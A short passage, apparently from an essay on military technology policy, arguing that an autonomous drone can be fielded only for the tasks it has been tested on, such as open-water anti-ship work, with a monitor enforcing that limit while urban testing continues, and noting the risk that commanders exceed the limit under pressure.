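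Often the best choice is to field the weapon for only part of its job. Testers usually know which parts of a drone's job they have tested. If it has done well against ships in open water but has never flown over a town, commanders could use it at sea now, with a monitor enforcing the boundary, while tests over towns continue. The military gets some of the benefit early and collects data from real use. The danger is that a commander under pressure will use the drone over a town anyway, because it is available and seems to work.
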